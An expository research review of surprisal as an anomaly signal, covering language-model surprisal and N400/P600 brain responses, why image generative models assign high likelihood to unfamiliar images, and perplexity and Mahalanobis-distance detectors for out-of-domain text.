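The simulation differs from human responses in several cases. "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served" reverses the usual roles and evokes a P600 in people, but the simulation also produced an N400. Li and Futrell attribute this to GPT-2, which gave "served" nearly the same average surprisal in the reversed sentences (5.49) as in the normal ones (5.50). In sentences with both a grammatical and a semantic error, such as "The victims reported robbery markets", the simulated P600 was too small. GPT-3 tended to suggest another noun, such as "masterminds", instead of restoring the missing "to".

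The researchers also chose λ separately for each study by looking at which value gave the right pattern, and it ranged from 0.6 to 2. For the "gardener" sentences they used 1.5 without a story and 0.8 with one, so the P600 that appeared with the story may be largely due to this change. The instructions to GPT-3 included "The hearty meal was devouring" and its correction as an example. When Li and Futrell replaced GPT-3's suggestions with similar-looking words, words of similar meaning and likely continuations, deep surprisal no longer predicted the P600 in any of the three trial-level tests. The split explains well how one total can produce two signals, but the evidence that it is the right split is weaker.

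### Which wave is surprisal?

Surprisal by itself predicts the N400 well. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3's surprisal with measures of semantic similarity, and argue in *Strong Prediction* that surprisal explains several N400 effects. But a rival account, retrieval-integration theory, links surprisal to the P600. In this theory, the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 reflects the effort of fitting that meaning into the text so far. Related words earlier in the text make a word's meaning easier to retrieve, even if the word makes no sense there. *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* presents a computer model of this theory in which the P600, but not the N400, tracks surprisal.

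The best evidence for this view comes from passages like "John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu." Here "menu" is unexpected, but it evokes a larger P600 and no larger N400 than when John has just entered the restaurant. Li and Futrell's account has trouble explaining this, since no word resembling "menu" would obviously repair the story, though readers might repair it by misremembering the first sentence.

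*On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) tested three German language models on this experiment and two similar ones. The models' surprisal did not consistently capture either wave. In the restaurant sentences, the smallest model's surprisal depended mainly on whether "menu" fitted the topic, so it correctly predicted no difference in the N400. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, wrongly predicted a difference because its surprisal reflected how implausible it is to open a menu after leaving. Krieger and colleagues point out that no single surprisal value could fully explain both waves, because the waves respond to different properties of a word in these experiments.

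### Surprise at each layer of a language model

A language model's output probabilities are just as ambiguous. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that every model tested assigned higher surprisal to semantic violations than to syntactic ones, but the ranges overlapped so much that a given surprisal could come from either. A low probability also doesn't capture distinctions that people make easily. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people rated impossible and inconceivable events about equally unlikely, with ratings near zero, yet they could tell the two kinds apart.

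Activations might preserve more of the difference. A language model computes its output in a series of layers, each transforming the activations from the previous one. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li et al., 2021) used the Gaussian detector described earlier at every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, small models from 2018 and 2019 with 12 layers each. It fit the detector to 1,000 ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus and scored a sentence by summing the scores of its tokens.

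They first tested it on BLiMP, 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The detector is right about a pair if it gives the unacceptable sentence the higher score. RoBERTa did best, with an accuracy of 0.830 at layer 11, slightly above the 0.801 that other researchers had obtained from GPT-2's probabilities. Ignoring the correlations between activations reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 0.755.

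In the early layers, the score mostly tracked word rarity. Activations for common words were near the center of the Gaussian and those for rare words were further out, whether or not the words fitted the sentence. This effect faded in later layers.

The researchers then used 12 sets of sentence pairs to compare three kinds of anomaly. In RoBERTa, grammatical anomalies raised the score from about layer 3 or 4, and semantic ones generally from layer 9. Commonsense anomalies, which describe something implausible but break no rule of language, hardly changed it at any layer. The next table shows how often RoBERTa scored the anomalous sentence as worse, first using the Gaussian at layer 11 and then using the probability it gave the bolded word when that word was hidden.

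| Kind of anomaly | Odd sentence | Gaussian | Word probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The cats won't **eating** the food that Mary gives them | 100% | 100% |
| Semantic | The cats won't **bake** the food that Mary gives them | 84% | 100% |
| Semantic | The plane sailed through the air and **laughed** on the runway | 91% | 98% |
| Commonsense | Prosecutors accuse **sheriffs** of committing a crime | 49% | 94% |
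| Commonsense | Corey's hamster **lifted** a nearby backpack | 75% | 45% |
| Commonsense | … which **waitress** the **customer** had served | 43% | Not tested |

RoBERTa's final probabilities thus detected the anomaly in the accused sheriffs example very well, while the Gaussian did no better than chance. The probabilities didn't detect every commonsense anomaly, as the hamster example shows. We can't compare results for the customer who served the waitress, because the method could handle only one changed word. The model also received different inputs for the two columns, a sentence with a blank to fill for one and the whole sentence for the other. So the anomaly may have left a trace in the activations that the Gaussian missed, perhaps in a direction where normal activations vary a lot.

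Even in 2021, the layer where the score first rose only partly indicated the type of anomaly. Sentences like "The pilot amazed the airplane" are semantically anomalous, yet they raised the score in early layers. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical anomalies stood out. The order of responses across layers also differs from the classic picture of the brain, in which the response to odd meanings comes before the response to bad grammar.

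### Newer models

The closest tests on more recent models use different methods, so they are partial replications at best. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 1,520 sentences such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and the same sentence ending in "sunlight". Classifiers trained at each layer to recognize the odd endings beat chance reliably only in layers 18 to 30, with a peak AUROC of 0.723 at layer 22.

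This agrees with the late appearance of semantic anomalies in RoBERTa. However, the study included no grammatical errors for comparison, and its classifier used only the average of the activations in a layer. Earlier layers may contain information that this average loses.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) calculated surprisal at the internal layers of 21 models by applying each model's final output step to earlier activations. Surprisal from early layers generally fitted quick measures, such as how long readers first look at a word. Surprisal from later layers tended to fit slower measures, including the N400, though some N400 data sets were exceptions. Internal layers of large models fitted human data at least as well as small models did, which suggests that the poor fit of large models to reading times comes partly from using only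 their last layer.

The strongest recent evidence that activations separate kinds of anomaly comes from probes. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo models to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The probes generally worked best in the middle layers. They did better than the models' own probabilities on three English tests of grammar, even though the errors in those tests were subtler than the damage in the training data. The probabilities did better than the probes on sentences that were grammatical but implausible.

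Probe scores and probabilities were only weakly to moderately correlated, with coefficients between 0.09 and 0.47. The probes also worked in other languages. On Swedish sentences, for example, a probe trained on English activations from the larger Gemma model reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for probability. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) describes directions in activation space that distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. Finding those directions required examples of each category.

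Probability is a much better guide to grammaticality when comparing two nearly identical sentences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. A matched pair keeps the meaning almost constant, so the remaining difference in probability reflects grammar. Among unrelated sentences, differences in meaning outweigh the effect of grammar, and Hu and colleagues confirmed with 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese that probability then separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. RoBERTa's 0.830 on BLiMP also comes from matched pairs, but someone monitoring real text rarely has a corrected version of each sentence for comparison.

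An operator also cannot assume that a layer useful in one model will be useful in another. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a simplified Mahalanobis score to the change in activations from each layer to the next, to detect backdoors rather than linguistic errors. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. The method therefore combines the scores from all layers into one number, which is sensible for raising an alarm but discards whatever the layer might have revealed about the cause.

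## Image models that assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images

In the language experiments, anomalies usually raised surprisal, even when surprisal didn't indicate what was wrong. With images, anomalies can lower surprisal so consistently that reversing a detector's scores would improve it.

A generative image model learns a probability density over images. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting such a model to a classifier's training data and rejecting any input with low density. By 2018, generative models seemed good enough for this method to work on photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that the method could fail badly.

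### House numbers under a model of photographs

Their main example used two collections of 32×32 color images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. They trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10:

- Glow is a normalizing flow, which converts an image into a vector of the same size through invertible steps and can therefore compute its density exactly.
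- PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts tokens.
- A variational autoencoder generates images from a compact code and only approximates their likelihood.

All three models assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on. The next table shows Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is an image's total surprisal divided by the number of color values it contains (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072).

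| Images | Bits per dimension (Glow trained on CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training photographs | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| A uniform gray image | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new photographs, by an average of about 1.08 bits per dimension, or 3,300 bits per image. This gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference to it.

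The effect disappears when the training and test data sets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers and correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, but this reversal did not occur when a model was trained on digits and tested on clothing.

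Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the two collections have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. Under a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², a value x has a surprisal of x²/2σ² plus a constant. Data that stay closer to 0 than the training data therefore have lower surprisal, and data that spread much more widely have much higher surprisal. The researchers extended this reasoning to a simplified version of Glow, using a rough approximation, and it predicted that house numbers would get higher likelihood whatever the model's parameter values. It also predicted that fading an image toward gray would raise its likelihood, and this happened for both collections.

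None of this explains why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number.

### The typical set

A Gaussian in many dimensions shows how a model can give its highest density to something it never generates. Suppose we draw 3,072 independent numbers, as many as in one of these images, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A point at distance r from the origin has log-density

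log p(x) = −r²/2 − (3072/2) log 2π

so the origin is the most probable point. But r² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is nearly always close to 3,072, and r is close to √3072 ≈ 55. The log-density at that distance is 3072/2 = 1,536 nats below the peak. The standard deviation of r is only about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 52 and 59 units from the origin.

Samples rarely fall near the origin because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 55. Discrete data behave in the same way. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, with a surprisal of 152 bits. A typical sequence has about 100 tails and a surprisal of about 469 bits.

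The typical set is the region where samples nearly always fall. Formally, a sequence of N examples belongs to it if

| −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, meaning the average surprisal of samples from p, and ε is a small tolerance. For a single draw from the Gaussian above, the condition is |r² − 3072|/2 ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell. The origin is outside the typical set because its surprisal is too *low*.

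Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the same thing happens in deep generative models. An all-black image had the highest density of any they tried on a model trained on images of clothing, but the model never generated one.

### Competing explanations

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to how visually simple an image is. They scored 12 data sets with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The model assigned the highest likelihood to single-color images, followed by characters and clothing on plain black backgrounds, and the lowest to random noise. When they averaged the noise over increasingly large blocks, its likelihood rose steadily.

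They also compressed each image as a PNG file and found a correlation of −0.94 between its compressed size and Glow's log-likelihood. Flagging images with large files gave an AUROC of 0.077 for detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, about as bad as the 0.083 from Glow's surprisal. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects diffusion models, which are newer models that generate images by gradually removing noise.

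A related explanation uses entropy. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, credit it to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. The logic is easy to derive. Let p be the distribution of photographs and q that of house numbers. Under a perfect model of p, photographs have an average surprisal of H(p), and house numbers have an average of

H(q) + D(q ‖ p)

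where D is the KL divergence. House numbers therefore look more normal than photographs whenever their entropy is lower by more than the divergence. In the other direction, photographs under a perfect model of house numbers average H(p) + D(p ‖ q), which must be greater than H(q) if photographs have the higher entropy. So the failure can happen in only one direction.

We can roughly separate the effects of simplicity and unfamiliarity in the Glow results by taking each model's score on the kind of image it was trained on as an estimate of entropy. House numbers are simpler than photographs, so they need 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.41 fewer bits per dimension. Being unfamiliar to the model trained on photographs adds 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.33 bits. Unfamiliarity does lower the likelihood, but simplicity has about four times as much effect.

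Typicality explains why images with very high density never appear among a model's samples. However, an unfamiliar image can have an ordinary surprisal. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same distribution as those for faces, so no test based on likelihood alone could tell the two kinds of image apart.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the effect comes from models estimating density badly. If no picture belongs to both collections, a perfect model of photographs should give house numbers almost no density. Such errors can produce the effect. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which a single Gaussian fits the data poorly and peaks at a point highly atypical of them.

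Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the collections are separate, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would give every picture some density. That density could still be minuscule, so their objection doesn't show that the models are correct. Kamkari and colleagues have a better objection. They treated images generated by a model as the normal data, which makes the model's density exactly right by definition. A model of clothing still assigned higher likelihood to unfamiliar digits than to its own samples. The failure can therefore occur without estimation error, although error may still explain why a model of photographs gives house numbers such high density.

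Correct detection doesn't prove that a model's densities are accurate, either. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes energy-based models that correctly gave these unfamiliar images lower likelihood, even though the densities they assigned to those images could be inaccurate.

Kamkari and colleagues' own explanation is geometric. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very thin region can have enormous density and almost no probability. For example, suppose a model in three dimensions puts nearly all its probability in a flat disk 1 unit wide and 10⁻⁷ units thick. It puts one millionth in a distant needle 1 unit long and 10⁻⁷ units thick in both other directions. The needle's density is about ten times the disk's, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

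Simple images are like the needle because they can vary in fewer independent ways. The number of ways an image can vary locally is called its local intrinsic dimension. Under this account, unlike the entropy argument, a model can be nearly perfect overall and still wrong about house numbers, because an error in a region of negligible volume hardly affects what the model generates.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

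Even a model with no errors faces Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible function f converts x into new coordinates, then

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Stretching spreads the same probability over more volume, which lowers the density. Suppose a normal image has density 8 and an anomalous one has density 1. If f stretches space by a factor of 16 around the normal image and by ½ around the anomalous one, their densities become 0.5 and 2, so the anomalous image now has the higher density. To give every point a chosen density s(x), f must stretch space by a factor of p(x)/s(x) around it, which it can do by changing a single coordinate.

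Testing for typicality doesn't avoid the problem, because if s(x) is 1 everywhere, every point has the average surprisal and the test flags nothing. Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, doesn't help either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

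Glow is a real example. It computes an image's log-density as the log-density of the converted vector plus the log of the determinant. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers were slightly less probable than photographs in the converted coordinates, as one would hope, but adding the determinant reversed the order. Coordinates aren't the whole explanation, though, because a version of Glow with the same determinant for every image also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers.

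The proof shows that density can't guarantee anomaly detection, but low density may still be a good sign of abnormality in well-chosen coordinates. Choosing those coordinates requires some idea of what the anomalies will be like.

### Comparing two likelihoods

One way to remove the dependence on coordinates is to divide by a second density:

score(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, which cancels in their ratio. Li and colleagues, in the 2025 critique of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection discussed earlier, note that Bayes' rule also requires a ratio. The probability that x comes from some other distribution depends on p(x | OOD)/p(x), and p(x) alone gives only the denominator.

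*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains a background model on randomly perturbed copies of the normal data, in the hope that it learns general statistics, such as how much of a picture is empty, but not what the picture shows. On DNA sequences, the likelihood ratio depended much less on the proportions of the four bases than likelihood alone did, and it reached an AUROC of 0.755. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 0.912 on images of house numbers.

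Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background model. If compressing an image takes L(x) bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with the first term also in bits per dimension. An image scores high if the trained model needs many more bits for it than a general-purpose compressor does. For example, a house number that costs 2.4 bits under the model and 1.5 under the compressor scores 0.9, while a photograph that costs 3.5 and 3.2 scores only 0.3. With Glow and a compressor called FLIF, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. Using PNG gave 0.787 and JPEG2000 gave 0.974, so the result depends on the compressor. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which uses the features of a classifier trained on labeled images, had reached 0.991.

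The correction helps less when the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the normal ones. PixelCNN++'s score rose only from 0.526 to 0.535 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, and fell from 0.642 to 0.589 on TinyImageNet, another photograph collection. Some of the objects in these collections also occur in CIFAR-10, so perfect separation isn't possible.

Most of these tests used cases where likelihood was known to fail. Kamkari and colleagues also tested the corrections in cases where likelihood works well. The table gives AUROCs, and all methods in a column use the same flow.

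| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CelebA faces | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

Both corrections made detection much worse in the easy direction. An operator can't tell whether to apply them without knowing whether the next anomaly will be simpler or more complex than normal data. The likelihood ratio also performed far worse on house numbers than in the original work.

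The last row is Kamkari and colleagues' own method, which flags an image if its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension is low. They estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which the image can vary appreciably under the model. The method needs no second model, and it still did well in the easy direction. However, it has two thresholds, and its AUROC is based on the best pair for each false-positive rate. Finding that pair requires examples of the anomalies, so an operator would probably do somewhat worse.

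### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 test flags a batch of images if its average surprisal is too far above or below the training average. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of batches of held-out normal images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged only 20% of batches of ten CIFAR-10 images and 74% of batches of 25. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing images, it flagged just 1% of batches of 25 NotMNIST images, fewer than the 5% of normal batches it flagged by mistake.

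Every image in a flagged batch came from the same unfamiliar source, which makes the task easier than finding one strange input among thousands of normal ones. Serrà and colleagues tried a single-image version of the test, which measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the average. It raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845 but lowered it on celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.458. Faces were slightly more surprising than CIFAR-10 photographs, but the two-sided test discards the direction of the difference.

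### Likelihood in representation space

Pixels record color and texture directly, but the subject of a picture only implicitly. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the likelihood of an image's representation, a vector of features computed by an already trained network called an encoder. They trained a small diffusion model on the representations of normal images and used it to calculate the likelihood of new representations. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but one trained on representations from a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned the house numbers lower likelihood.

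In a larger test, the normal images came from ImageNet-1K and the unfamiliar ones from four other collections. The next table compares average AUROCs for likelihood and for a simple method based on the distance to nearby training examples. Neither detector used labels, although some encoders had been trained with them.

| Encoder | Encoder trained on labels? | Likelihood | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
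| ViT | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 |

When Ding and colleagues also gave the diffusion model the ViT's predicted class for each image, its AUROC rose to 0.964, slightly above Mahalanobis distance (0.960) and the best other method (0.962).

So a surprise score can compete with specialized methods, but only with a suitable encoder. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of score. With MAE, the AUROC for one collection of plant and animal photographs was 0.414, so likelihood again tended to rank unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones. The two best encoders had also trained on larger collections than ImageNet-1K, and may already have learned features suited to the "unfamiliar" images. The method is a feature-level detector fitted on normal data, like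 a Mahalanobis detector but with a far more flexible density model.

It is unclear whether better density models would improve detection. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 representations and found that detection was better when the model fit normal images better. Li and colleagues found the opposite with Gaussians fitted to the features of a ResNet-50. As they replaced the estimated covariance with a cruder one, the fit got worse and detection steadily improved. The two experiments used different encoders and density models, so they don't directly contradict each other.

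A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how a worse model can be a better detector. Normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the normal data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model with its mean far to the left flags the largest values and reaches 0.921. The shifted model does better only because its mean happens to lie on the opposite side of 0 from the anomalies. If the anomalies were centered on −2, its AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855.

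### Asking the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that moving to features can't solve the problem in general. A feature-based detector measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, not whether the image comes from another distribution. As the earlier example of cats and dogs showed, a classifier may never learn the features that would distinguish unfamiliar images from the training images. To estimate how much information is missing, they trained a linear classifier on features from both normal and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance. Even with features from the largest encoder they tested, a version of DINOv2, the linear classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of unfamiliar classes.

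That still leaves a lot of usable information, and existing detectors fell well short of this limit. Much of the shortfall came from irrelevant features. Variants such as relative Mahalanobis distance are designed to reduce the influence of these features, but they also rely only on normal data.

Another popular approach flags images when a classifier is unsure of the label. Li and colleagues argue that a photograph of two familiar objects also makes a classifier unsure, and that an unfamiliar image may not make it unsure. Across 14 classifiers, thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

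One possible remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train the classifier on some unfamiliar images as examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

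## Perplexity and embedding distance on out-of-domain text

Developers often train a language model on one kind of text and then use it on another. A summarizer trained on BBC articles might receive one from CNN, or a classifier trained on film reviews might receive a restaurant review. Perplexity detects some of these changes almost perfectly, but it ranks others backward, with lower perplexity on the new text than on text like the training data, much as likelihood does with images.

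### Background shift and semantic shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into two groups. Semantic features help a classifier choose the right label, as "beautifully" helps it recognize a positive review. Background features, such as "movie" or "book", are equally common under every label. A background shift mainly changes the style or subject matter, while a semantic shift mainly changes the features that determine the label, usually because the text belongs to a class that was missing from the training data.

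They compared two scores, neither of which required examples of unfamiliar text. The first was perplexity under a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the normal text. The second was the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier of about the same size, meaning the highest probability it assigned to any label. They treated low confidence as a sign of anomaly. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Normal text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
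|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp reviews of businesses | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews of businesses | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

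Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 background shifts they tested and worse in both semantic shifts. To see why, let s be the semantic features of a text x and b its background features, and assume that the two are independent. Then the surprisal of the text is

−log p(x) = −log p(s) − log p(b)

while the classifier's probability for a label y is

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) · p(b | y) · p(y) ∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

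The background term cancels because it is the same for every label, so a background shift doesn't change an ideal classifier's confidence. Surprisal responds to both background and semantic shifts, but ordinary variation in the background can hide a semantic shift. Suppose the surprisal of normal articles follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 40 bits, mostly because of differences in style. The AUROC is then only 0.57 for an unfamiliar topic that adds 10 bits, compared with 0.96 for a change of genre that adds 100 bits.

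The classifier's low AUROC on Yelp reviews may not be a fault. RoBERTa, which had learned to recognize positive reviews from SST-2, classified 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of new SST-2 reviews correctly. An operator who only wants to know when the classifier is likely to be wrong has little reason to flag Yelp reviews.

### Why repetition lowers perplexity

Arora and colleagues also tested examples that other researchers had designed to make classifiers fail. The classifier's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One set of examples added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence. Perplexity was usually lower on this padded text than on the original kind, giving an AUROC of 0.196. On pairs of sentences that were the same except for one word, which was replaced with its opposite, the AUROC was 0.045.

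Language models give high probability to phrases that have already appeared in a text, so repetition lowers average surprisal. Suppose a 20-token text averages 5 bits per token, and someone adds 20 repetitive tokens that average 1 bit. The total rises from 100 to 120 bits, but the average falls to 3 bits and perplexity falls from 32 to 8.

Repetitive text resembles the plain images to which likelihood models gave high likelihoods. Reversing the score wouldn't be a general solution here either, because perplexity ranked the unfamiliar text correctly on another set of sentence pairs with many words in common. Researchers had generated those pairs from templates, and the AUROC was 0.983.

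### The perplexity of a model's own output

Ren and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how improbable their BBC summarizer's own summary was, given the article, rather than how improbable the article was. They compared this with scores based on the summary's embedding, a single vector representing the whole text. The next table shows the AUROCs for recognizing that an article or conversation came from another source.

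| Score computed on the summary | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Casual dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier trained with background text | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Perplexity was below chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. A common mistake was summarizing CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can have low perplexity even when it fits the article badly, which may partly explain the poor result.

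### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The relative distance measures whether a summary looks more like the training data or more like text in general. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the model's final-layer activations over all the tokens of the summary to get its embedding, w.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of reference summaries from the BBC training data, and calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance D²_BBC(w).
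3. Fit a second Gaussian to the embeddings of summaries that the model writes for a broad collection of web pages, and calculate D²_web(w).
4. Subtract the second distance from the first: RMD(w) = D²_BBC(w) − D²_web(w).

A high score means the summary fits the web Gaussian much better than the BBC one. Each squared distance equals −2 times the log density, plus a constant, so the score amounts to a likelihood ratio like the ones used for images.

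Subtraction removes variation unrelated to the source. For example, suppose both Gaussians are centered on zero and have two independent axes. Both have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis. Along the second, the standard deviation is 1 for the BBC Gaussian and 5 for the web Gaussian. An unusual BBC summary at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9 under both, so its relative score is 0. A summary from another source at (1, 2.5) has a squared distance of 7.25 under the BBC Gaussian and 1.25 under the web Gaussian, so its relative score is 6. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance would have ranked the BBC summary as more anomalous.

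The classifier in the last row of the table is a logistic regression trained to distinguish the same two sets of embeddings. It had a higher AUROC than the relative distance on other news sources, but it gave them about the same scores as Reddit stories and dialogues. The relative distance scored other news between BBC articles and these more distant sources, and that ordering is more useful to an operator who wants to accept moderately unfamiliar text.

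The same idea applies to token probabilities. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) calculate the ratio between a model's likelihoods for a text before and after fine-tuning on normal data, and report that it detects unfamiliar text effectively. The ratio should also reduce the problem with repetition, since both versions of the model can easily predict repeated phrases.

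### Unfamiliar text that a model handles well

Ren and colleagues also trained an English-to-French translation model and tested it on text from other domains. None of their methods detected legal text as out-of-domain. The highest AUROC was 0.511, and the relative distance on translations scored 0.355. One likely reason is that the legal text shared a lot of vocabulary with the training data. About 49% of its distinct words also appeared in a sample of the training data, the highest share of any test set.

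However, the legal translations were among the model's best. Failing to flag unfamiliar text matters less for *selective generation*, in which a system shows an output only when it is likely to be good.

To test this, the researchers measured how well each score predicted quality, as judged by human ratings for summaries and an automatic measure for translations. The next table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. "Familiar" means the input came from the same source as the training data.

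| Score | Summaries, familiar | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

The combined score adds an output's percentile ranks on perplexity and embedding distance. Perplexity was a fairly good guide to quality on familiar text but became less reliable on unfamiliar text. For summaries of casual dialogues, its τ with quality was only 0.068. Distance was a weak guide to quality within familiar text, but it helped to identify sources that the model handled badly. Perplexity was therefore still useful for predicting quality, even where it was a poor detector of unfamiliar text.

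### One Gaussian for many clusters

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that a single Gaussian describes these embeddings badly. When they plotted embeddings from translation models, they found several clusters. In classification, researchers can fit a separate Gaussian to each class, but text generation has no obvious classes. The center of a single Gaussian may lie between clusters, so a strange text that falls there would look normal.

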